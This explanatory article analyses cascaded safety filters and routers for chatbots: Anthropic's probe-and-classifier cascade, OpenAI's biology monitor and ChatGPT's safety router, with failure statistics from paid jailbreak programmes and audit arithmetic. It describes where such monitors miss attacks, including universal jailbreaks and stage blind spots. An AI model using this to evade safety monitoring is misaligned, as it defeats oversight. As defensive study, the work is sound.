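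Anthropic ran its final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the verdicts. Out of every million exchanges, the first stage escalated about 55,000 and the system would have refused about 500. If the system had refused everything the first stage escalated, it would have refused about 110 times as many exchanges.

The drawback is that the cascade blocks an exchange only if the first stage escalates it. If the second stage and its threshold stay the same, adding a first stage can't catch any attack that the second stage would have missed alone, and it may miss some that the second stage would have caught. A developer can partly make up for this by making the second stage stricter, since the first stage has already removed many of the harmless exchanges that it might wrongly block.

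### From one classifier to a probe and a classifier

Anthropic's older system used one classifier for the user's message and another for Claude's answer. The second received only the answer, and some harmful answers look harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 that reads the question and the answer together as Claude writes. This needed 50% more compute.

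Anthropic then built a two-stage cascade. The first stage was a small model, and the second was an exchange classifier about three times its size, based on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. In the final system, an activation probe replaced the small model. The table gives compute relative to the older system, which is set at 100. A serious failure is an attack that drew detailed answers to at least six of eight test questions about weapons.

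| System | Relative compute | Traffic escalated | Traffic refused | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | – | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | – | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 queries |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 queries |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 5.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 queries |

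The two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from the updated second-stage classifier, so cascading contributed a factor of only about 2. The first stage ran on everything and used a third as much compute as the second. Compute per exchange was therefore roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second stage on everything, and it could not have fallen below 0.33 even with no escalation.

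The probe adds almost no compute, which removes that minimum. Nearly all the remaining compute goes to the 5.5% of exchanges that reach the second stage. That is 0.055 on the same scale, about an eighth of the earlier figure, which agrees with the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for its first generation of classifiers. Lowering the threshold would add little compute, since escalating twice as many exchanges would raise the relative compute only from 3.5 to about 7.

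Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, but that figure compares the final system with the 0.38% rate in the original 2025 study. In the newer paper, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one, so the cascade's main benefit was reduced compute.

### How the probe reads an unfinished answer

The probe scores each token using activations from every layer of Claude. It has to classify an answer while Claude is still writing it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If an answer starts out harmless and turns harmful later, the label "harmful" is wrong for the opening.

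Cunningham and colleagues handle this in two ways. They average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, much as the selected Gemini probe does over ten. They also weight the training error at each position *t* according to the averaged score *z*ₜ there:

weight of position *t* = exp(*z*ₜ) ÷ (sum of exp(*z*) over all positions)

If the averaged score is −3 in the innocent opening and +3 in the harmful passage, a position in the passage has e⁶, or about 400, times the weight of one in the opening. Training therefore hardly penalises the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. In an exchange labelled harmless, a stretch that scores +3 also gets most of the weight, so training penalises the probe severely for that score. In the researchers' tests, using both methods worked better than using either alone.

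After escalation, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's and uses the total to decide whether to block the answer. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack campaigns, a combination of a probe and a classifier let fewer attacks through than either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights using the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.

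These exchanges also give the best indication of how many attacks the first stage misses. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. A threshold that escalates 5.5% of traffic flags far more, so the probe should miss even fewer attacks. But these were old attacks whose makers had never faced the probe. The researchers also cut every exchange off at 20,000 tokens, so the results don't cover inputs as long as those that defeated the older Gemini probes.

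### What eight failures can show

Outside testers found the serious failures through a programme that paid up to $35,000 for a successful attack. The single exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade had almost the same failure rate, at 0.0089 and 0.0088 per thousand queries. The final system's rate was 0.0051. These rates are very uncertain because they are based on few failures.

If failures occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*. A 95% interval for the rate contains every value that would make the observed count reasonably likely. For example, if one failure is observed, the 95% interval for the expected number of failures runs from 0.03 to 5.6.

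| System | Failures per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap. The two-stage cascade's estimated failure rate is 0.99 times that of the exchange classifier, but the 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.16 to about 10. The cascade's true failure rate could therefore be about a sixth of the exchange classifier's or ten times as high. The researchers would have needed about two million queries for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate.

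Even the final system's improvement over the oldest one is uncertain. If the two were equally strong, the final system would still have had at most one of their 14 combined failures about 15% of the time. The evidence of improvement is better for the three newer systems together, which had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 22.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the cascade. The two-stage version had a newer classifier in its second stage, which may have made up for attacks that the first stage missed. Between the two campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave the testers sample questions with grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on more questions. The final system also protected a different Claude model, which may itself have refused more. To isolate the cascade's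 effect, Anthropic would have to test the same second stage with and without a first stage.

The attack times are also inconclusive. The one successful attack on the final system took 30 hours to develop, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the longest minimum for any system. But with only one successful attack, the minimum is also the average, and the two-stage cascade had a higher average of 33 hours.

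No tester in the paid programme found an attack on either cascade that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the programme did find universal attacks on the two-stage version, with substantial effort. The failure rates exclude these attacks, so they measure how the system held up against the programme's testers, not against the most capable attackers.

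Cunningham and colleagues also don't say which stage missed the attacks. If it was the first, Anthropic should lower that stage's threshold or retrain it, but neither change would help with attacks that reached the second stage and passed.

### Why the recalls multiply

*Recall* is the share of hazardous inputs that a classifier catches, or 1 minus its miss rate. When only the second stage can block, a hazardous input has to be caught twice, so

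system recall = (first stage's recall) × (second stage's recall on the hazardous inputs it receives)

If the first stage escalates 90% of hazardous inputs and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Even a perfect second stage could not raise the system's recall above 90%, because the other 10% of hazardous inputs never reach it.

Developers usually measure the second stage on its own test set, not on the inputs the first stage passes to it. The product of the two stages' detection rates is then only an estimate of the system's rate, because the stages may tend to miss the same inputs. If they do, the first stage's misses include inputs that the second would have missed anyway, and the system's detection rate is higher than the product.

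Software bugs can lower recall too. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as effective jailbreaks, even when the classifiers worked.

### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI uses a different kind of first stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that decides whether content is related to biology at all. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides whether it falls into a dangerous category and should be blocked. The two tiers check users' messages, the output of outside tools and the model's answers. (They are separate from the system that chooses which model answers a ChatGPT request.)

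Recognising a topic is easier than recognising danger. A dangerous question presented as coursework may look harmless, but it is still about biology, so the topic classifier should escalate it. The second tier therefore also has to process a great deal of real coursework.

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold so that it would catch at least 95% of biology-related content.

| Tier | Task | Recall | Precision |
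|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Tell biology from other content | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Tell dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that belong to the category. About a quarter of the items the topic classifier flagged were not about biology, but these errors only cause extra calls to the monitor. About a third of the items the monitor flagged were acceptable, and in use those flags would block legitimate answers.

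Multiplying the two recalls gives a combined recall of 80.4%. Out of 1,000 dangerous items, the topic classifier would miss 40 and the monitor would miss another 156. Even if both recalls were measured on the same 1,000 items, the system could catch anywhere from 798 to 838 of them. It would catch 798 if the two tiers never missed the same item, and 838 if the monitor would also have missed everything the classifier missed.

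On these figures, the second tier is the weaker one, so a cascade's bottleneck isn't always its first stage. A perfect monitor would cut the misses from 196 to 40, while a perfect topic classifier would cut them only to 162.

The 80.4% does not estimate how OpenAI's system performs on real traffic, because the two recalls come from different tests. The topic classifier's test resembled ordinary traffic, and its recall covers all biology, most of which is harmless. Its recall on dangerous biology could be higher if such requests tend to use obvious technical terms, or lower if people disguise them. OpenAI made the monitor's test deliberately hard by including borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed. The filters also add to the model's own refusals. Without the filters, ChatGPT agent still gave a safe answer to 87.9% of challenging prompts from expert testers.

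For GPT-5, OpenAI used the same two models and reprinted the earlier figures without retesting the models. Outside testers provided some new evidence. Nineteen people with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours attacking GPT-5 and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these produced information practically useful for weapons, and says its monitor would have blocked all three. In a larger campaign, 277 of 28,367 attempts got past GPT-5. OpenAI reviewed 60 of these and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

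This result is encouraging, but the 60 examples came from only six kinds of attack, ten from each. If attacks of the same kind tend to succeed or fail together, the sample is effectively six, and a monitor that stops all six could still miss up to 39% of all kinds. The UK AI Security Institute found one attack that evaded every layer, which OpenAI said it was patching.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stronger first tier that also covers cybersecurity. This tier adds classifiers that read the model's activations to the older topic classifiers, and it escalates content if any of them flags it. Two classifiers that each miss 4% of dangerous items would both miss only 0.16% if their mistakes were independent, but still 4% if they missed the same items.

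With the old monitor behind it, even the optimistic case would raise the system's recall only from 80.4% to 83.7%. OpenAI says the current monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. OpenAI now also tests the two tiers together, which avoids multiplying recalls from unrelated tests. However, it again uses deliberately hard examples rather than a sample of ordinary traffic.

### An open cascade that anyone can measure

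Outside researchers can't measure the stages of these systems separately, because neither company has released them. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) offer an open alternative in *GLiNER Guard*. They released a family of small safety classifiers and paired a 147-million-parameter one with YuFeng-XGuard, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The cascade uses an ordinary confidence threshold, so the small model can also flag an input as unsafe by itself, unlike Anthropic's first stage.

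They tested the cascade on PolyGuard, a safety benchmark in many languages, and reported *F1* for the unsafe class. F1 combines recall and precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| System | Prompts escalated | F1 on prompts | Responses escalated | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 66.2 | 0% | 49.1 |
| Cascade, threshold 0.95 | 43% | 77.4 | 35% | 65.0 |
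| Cascade, threshold 0.99 | 62% | 81.1 | 58% | 70.2 |
| Large model alone | 100% | 85.8 | 100% | 79.2 |

Confidence helps somewhat in choosing which prompts to escalate. Escalating 43% of prompts by confidence closes 57% of the gap between the two models, while escalating the same share at random would close very roughly 43%.

Judging by the last two rows, the small model is probably overconfident on some of the inputs it keeps. Escalated inputs get the large model's verdict, so the cascade can differ from the large model only on inputs that the small model kept. At the higher threshold, the small model kept only responses on which it was at least 99% confident, yet the cascade's F1 was still 9 points below the large model's. If its confidence scores were calibrated, at most 1% of the kept verdicts would be wrong. Errors that rare could explain the gap only if less than about 4% of the responses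 in the benchmark were unsafe, which would be unusual for a safety test. Minko and colleagues leave a fuller analysis of calibration to future work.

The saving is also doubtful when many prompts are escalated. Handling one request at a time, the small model takes 0.020 seconds and the large one 0.051. With 62% of prompts escalated, the average time per prompt is 0.020 + 0.62 × 0.051, or about 0.052 seconds, slightly more than running the large model on everything. Processing many requests at once may change this, and ordinary traffic would probably be escalated far less often than a benchmark full of difficult cases.

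F1 is not enough to judge a safety filter. A filter with 90% precision and 70% recall has the same F1 as one with 70% precision and 90% recall, but misses three times as many hazardous inputs. Because both of these models are open, anyone can run them on a labelled set of hazardous inputs and measure the cascade's recall at each threshold. Running them on a separate sample of ordinary traffic gives the share of inputs that each threshold would escalate. Plotting recall against that share shows how much recall each extra call to the large model adds.

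## Routers that send risky requests to a safer model

Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters either allow or block an answer. But when someone tells a chatbot about thoughts of suicide, blocking the answer may do more harm than giving a careful one. A company can instead use a router to send such messages to a model that handles them better. If the router misclassifies one of these messages as ordinary, the default model answers it.

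### ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the router that ChatGPT gained in August 2025. The router chose between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones, based on the conversation's type, complexity and tool needs, and on explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness. These signals are poor indicators of danger, since a person with a delusion may prefer an answer that supports the delusion.

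In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced a second use for the router. ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI said that in its tests reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

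By 28 September, OpenAI was testing the system on users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system routed each message separately and that each switch was temporary. He said a sensitive message could go to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations.

On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast default model, to better recognise and respond to distress. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Instant now performed "just as well" as the reasoning model on these conversations. Because Instant also answered sooner, the router began sending them to it when the user had selected another fast model or the automatic setting.

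This update made the router's mistakes less important. In the earlier formula for extra harm, *H* × *k* × (*e*₁ − *e*₂), a better router lowers *k*, the share of hazardous inputs that stay with the default model. OpenAI instead lowered *e*₁, the default model's error rate. Suppose the default model mishandles 20% of distressed conversations and the safer one 5%, and the router leaves 400 of 1,000 such conversations with the default model. The two models then mishandle 110 conversations. Halving the router's misses would reduce the total to 80, but making the default model as good as the safer one would reduce it to 50, even if the router missed every case.

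From then on, the router mattered mainly for people who had chosen another model, such as the older GPT-4o. OpenAI claimed that the new Instant model was as good as the reasoning model, but the results it published that month compare the Instant model only with its predecessor and GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record what happened next. Go, Plus and Pro are paid plans, of which Go is the cheapest.

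| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 arrives, and its automatic setting still picks a model for each query |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI stops switching Free and Go users to a reasoning model for hard questions |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 models |
| 6 August 2026 | Plus and Pro users get an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider for how much it thinks |
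| 14 September 2026 | OpenAI stops switching Plus and Pro users for hard questions, but ChatGPT can still switch "for safety purposes" |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 starts to become the default model in chats for Plus and Pro users |

Safety switching outlasted the router's original purpose. In October 2026, OpenAI still told users on its help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* that ChatGPT could switch models automatically for safety. By 5 December, OpenAI had removed that sentence and the neighbouring ones about hard questions, so it may only have been shortening the page.

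It is also unclear whether a safety switch still changes which model answers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that since August 2026, one model has given Plus and Pro users both quick replies and longer reasoning. If switching means that the same model thinks for longer, the two stages would probably share more blind spots than two separately trained models.

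Routing each message separately can miss danger that builds slowly. Someone may grow more hopeless over fifty messages without any single message standing out. OpenAI later announced updates to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time from subtle cues.

### What users objected to

Many subscribers were angry that OpenAI overrode their choice of model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes complaints from paying users who wanted to stay with GPT-4o or GPT-5 when a conversation turned emotional. Tech Edition (2025) reported that they also could not turn the routing off. One Reddit user complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers".

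The router also seemed to react to much more than acute distress. The Decoder reported a user's technical analysis in which harmless emotional or personal messages and questions about the chatbot's own persona often went to a stricter model. This was one person's analysis, but it fits Turley's reference to "sensitive and emotional topics" in general.

ChatGPT didn't announce the switches, so they were hard to recognise. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user found answers labelled as GPT-5's in conversations set to GPT-4o. The user couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the model or mislabelled the answers.

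Turley replied that the routing resembled ChatGPT's existing practice of sending hard questions to a reasoning model, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. His statement included no way to opt out. An opt-out would have weakened the safeguard, since the people most attached to GPT-4o might have been the most likely to use it.

### The error rates OpenAI has published

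On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published results for the updated default model in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The scores in the table are the shares of acceptable answers on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The other figures are OpenAI's estimates for real traffic.

| | Score before | Score after | Fall in undesired answers in real traffic | Share of all messages |
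|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 65% | 0.01% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | about 80% | 0.03% |

Mental health clinicians also compared answers from the new model and GPT-4o, and judged 39% to 52% fewer of the new model's answers undesirable. Any two clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of answers, so even expert ratings are uncertain.

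OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases in which its existing models were falling short, so the error rates don't show how often ChatGPT fails people in distress in average traffic. Choosing many of the conversations because the old model had failed in them also exaggerates the improvement.

No published figure gives the share of distressed conversations that the router left with the default model. The scores measure how a model answers conversations it has already received, and the estimates for real traffic measure ChatGPT's answers as a whole. OpenAI attributes the improvement on self-harm to the new model and other safeguards, so the router may have contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

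The estimates for real traffic also depend on OpenAI's ability to find the relevant conversations. OpenAI says detecting signs of suicide or self-harm remains an area of research. In a footnote, it says it must accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, but it doesn't give that share. If the measuring system and the router miss the same subtle messages, neither the estimates nor the router's records will include them.

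Because these messages are rare, some needless switches are almost inevitable. By OpenAI's estimate, about 500 in a million messages would show signs of suicidal thoughts. If a router caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would switch 450 messages correctly and about 10,000 needlessly. Raising the threshold would reduce needless switches but leave more distressed people with the default model. This tradeoff matters much less if the default model handles distress well.

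### Choosing a fair baseline

If one model can handle every request safely, a company may not need a router. A test of a safety router should therefore compare it with the best single model. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) shows that the result depends on how the evaluator chooses that model.

LLMRouterBench, a large benchmark for routers, uses the test results to pick whichever model did best on them. A company can't do this because it has to choose its model before it knows which requests will come.

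Suppose model A responds harmfully to 5% of dangerous requests of known kinds and model B to 8%, so a company deploys A. Then a new kind of request appears, on which A fails 20% of the time, B 6% and a router 12%. The router fails twice as often as B, but without it the company would have been using A, and the router prevents two-fifths of A's failures.

Choosing the single model in hindsight can only make it look better, because the evaluator picks the lowest harm rate from a list that includes the model the company would have chosen. Shihab and colleagues proved the direction of this bias, and Bhatti and Vaddina later measured its size on safety tests.

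Bhatti and Vaddina's main data came from HELM Safety, a set of published results in which 44 language models had responded to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Two AI judges had rated the responses, and the researchers counted a response as harmful if either judge had rated it harmful. They trained routers to predict from a request's text how likely each model was to respond harmfully.

They then split the requests into training and test sets in two ways. In a random split, both sets contained the same categories. In a held-out split, some categories appeared only in the test set, as would happen if users began making a new kind of dangerous request.

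Choosing the single model in hindsight lowered its harm rate by 0.003 to 0.030 with familiar categories (0.3 to 3.0 fewer harmful responses per 100 requests) and by 0.045 to 0.113 with held-out categories. The table gives harm rates from a second run with held-out categories. In each row, the router and the single model come from the same pool.

| Models available | Single model, chosen in hindsight | Single model, chosen in advance | Router |
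|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router looks worse than a single model in every row if the evaluator picks that model after seeing the test results, and slightly better if the evaluator picks it without seeing them. With all 44 models available, each test set had at least one model that gave no harmful responses, so even a perfect router could only have tied with the model picked in hindsight.

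### How much routing added

The router's small advantage over the fairly chosen model came almost entirely from picking a better single model, not from matching requests to models. Bhatti and Vaddina gave each model *i* a score for each request and sent the request to the model with the lowest score:

score = *λ* × (predicted harm of model *i* on this request) + (1 − *λ*) × (average predicted harm of model *i*)

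The router follows its prediction for each request when *λ* = 1 and sends every request to the same model when *λ* = 0. Bhatti and Vaddina set *λ* on the training data. With held-out categories, it was 0 in nearly every case.

In 82% to 91% of these tests, the router sent every request to the model that a company would have chosen in advance. In most of the rest, it sent every request to a different model. With two models available, it used both in only 0.5% of cases, and with larger pools it never used more than one.

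On unfamiliar categories, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.65, which was too low to justify more switching, and routing added little. Bhatti and Vaddina estimate that, with 44 models available, a router with *λ* = 1 would have needed an AUROC of about 0.68 to match the fairly chosen model. With two models, it would have needed 0.79. On familiar categories, the AUROC was 0.86 and the router used several models. Its harm rate there was 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points lower than even that of the single model chosen in hindsight.

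The cascades they tested also gained little from escalation. Of 96 cascades, 16 produced less harm than single models chosen in advance for the same planned budget, by at most 0.47 percentage points. Six of the 16 cost more than planned. Thirteen of the 16 completed users' tasks as well as before, but in 12 of those the reduction in harm came from the cheap model itself, so a company could have run that model alone. In the thirteenth, escalation reduced harm by 5.68 points. Developers should therefore test the first stage alone before crediting a cascade with the result.

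Using the safest model for everyone has a drawback too, because the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A chatbot company that did this would annoy many users to protect a few, which is the problem routing is supposed to solve.

### How far to trust the result

*False Floors* is a single paper by two researchers at Quantiphi Analytics, and the size of its main effect varies widely. They used seven sets of safety tests and found a large penalty from hindsight only on HELM's harmful requests. Only three of the seven met the statistical criterion they had set in advance. On LLMRouterBench's own data, there was no penalty from hindsight with all 20 models available, even when whole datasets were held out.

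The HELM result depends heavily on one category and on the judges. With two models, removing the 100 requests about copyright reduced the difference between held-out and familiar categories from 0.041 to 0.011. With all 44 models, the shortfall relative to hindsight on held-out categories was 0.113 when either judge could mark a response as harmful, but only 0.012 when a GPT model was the only judge. With small pools of models, the shortfall was still larger on held-out categories than on familiar ones under each judge.

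The paper's advice does not depend on these numbers. A company can't choose a model using results it doesn't have yet, so a fair test shouldn't either. The finding that routers collapse to a single model is less general, because those routers read only the request's text and had few training examples. A company with far more data might predict harm better.

A fair test of ChatGPT's router would compare it with the improved default model alone, using kinds of distress absent from the router's training data. The test would also count the distressed messages that the router did not send to the safer model, which requires checking messages it classified as ordinary.

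### Random audits of kept inputs

The simplest way to find what a router or first stage has missed is to draw kept inputs at random and have a person or a stronger model check them. In the invented service with a million requests, the first stage keeps 949,650 requests after the shift, of which 600 are hazardous. The chance of finding at least one hazardous request in *n* random checks is

1 − (1 − 600/949,650)ⁿ

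It reaches 95% at about 4,750 checks. If the second stage does the checking, this adds about 9% to the 50,350 requests it already receives.

If 4,750 random checks turn up no hazardous requests, the operator can be 95% confident that the service kept no more than about 600 such requests. Lowering that limit to 60 would take ten times as many checks.

Regular audits can also reveal a shift that doesn't show in the escalation rate. Before the shift, the service kept 100 hazardous requests, so an audit of 4,750 requests would find 0.5 of them on average, and at least one about 39% of the time. After the shift, the average rises to 3. If the operator investigates whenever an audit finds three or more, about 1.4% of audits before the shift would trigger a false alarm, while each audit after it would have a 58% chance of detecting the change. Over four audits, the chance of detecting it at least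 once is 97%.

These figures assume that the checker makes no mistakes. If a stronger model wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, an audit of 4,750 produces about 47 false findings alongside the three real ones, so people have to review everything it flags. If it also misses hazardous requests, the audit undercounts them. For conversations about mental health, disagreement among the clinicians would add uncertainty.

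OpenAI already samples random responses to real users to measure sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It found 69% less sycophancy among free users of GPT-5's fast model than with GPT-4o, and 75% less among paying users. Distress is much rarer, so measuring it would require a larger sample. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts and a router leaves a tenth of those with the default model, finding one of these missed messages with 95% probability would take about 60,000 checks. Software could do most of the reading, but people would still have to review some very private conversations.

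Targeted audits need fewer checks because they sample from groups where hazards are more common, such as requests that scored just below the threshold, requests unlike the training data, or conversations that users reported. Suppose 400 of the 600 kept hazards are among the 20,000 requests closest to the threshold. One in 50 of those requests is hazardous, so checking about 150 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one hazard.

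But a targeted audit misses whatever its selection rule leaves out. The other 200 hazards score as clearly harmless, so an audit near the threshold would never find them. Auditors would have to check about 13,900 of the remaining 929,650 requests at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

An operator can combine the two methods by checking a larger share of the suspicious requests and a smaller random share of the rest. To estimate the total, the operator counts each hazard found as the number of requests that one check represents. If the operator checks 1,000 of the 20,000 requests near the threshold, each hazard found there counts as 20. If the operator checks 4,000 of the rest, each hazard found there counts as about 232. Twenty finds near the threshold and one elsewhere would give an estimate of 632 hazards, close to the true 600. Without the one find elsewhere, the estimate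 would be 400, so the operator should also report how many hazards the random checks could have missed. If 4,000 random checks found none, there could still be up to about 700 hazards among the rest.
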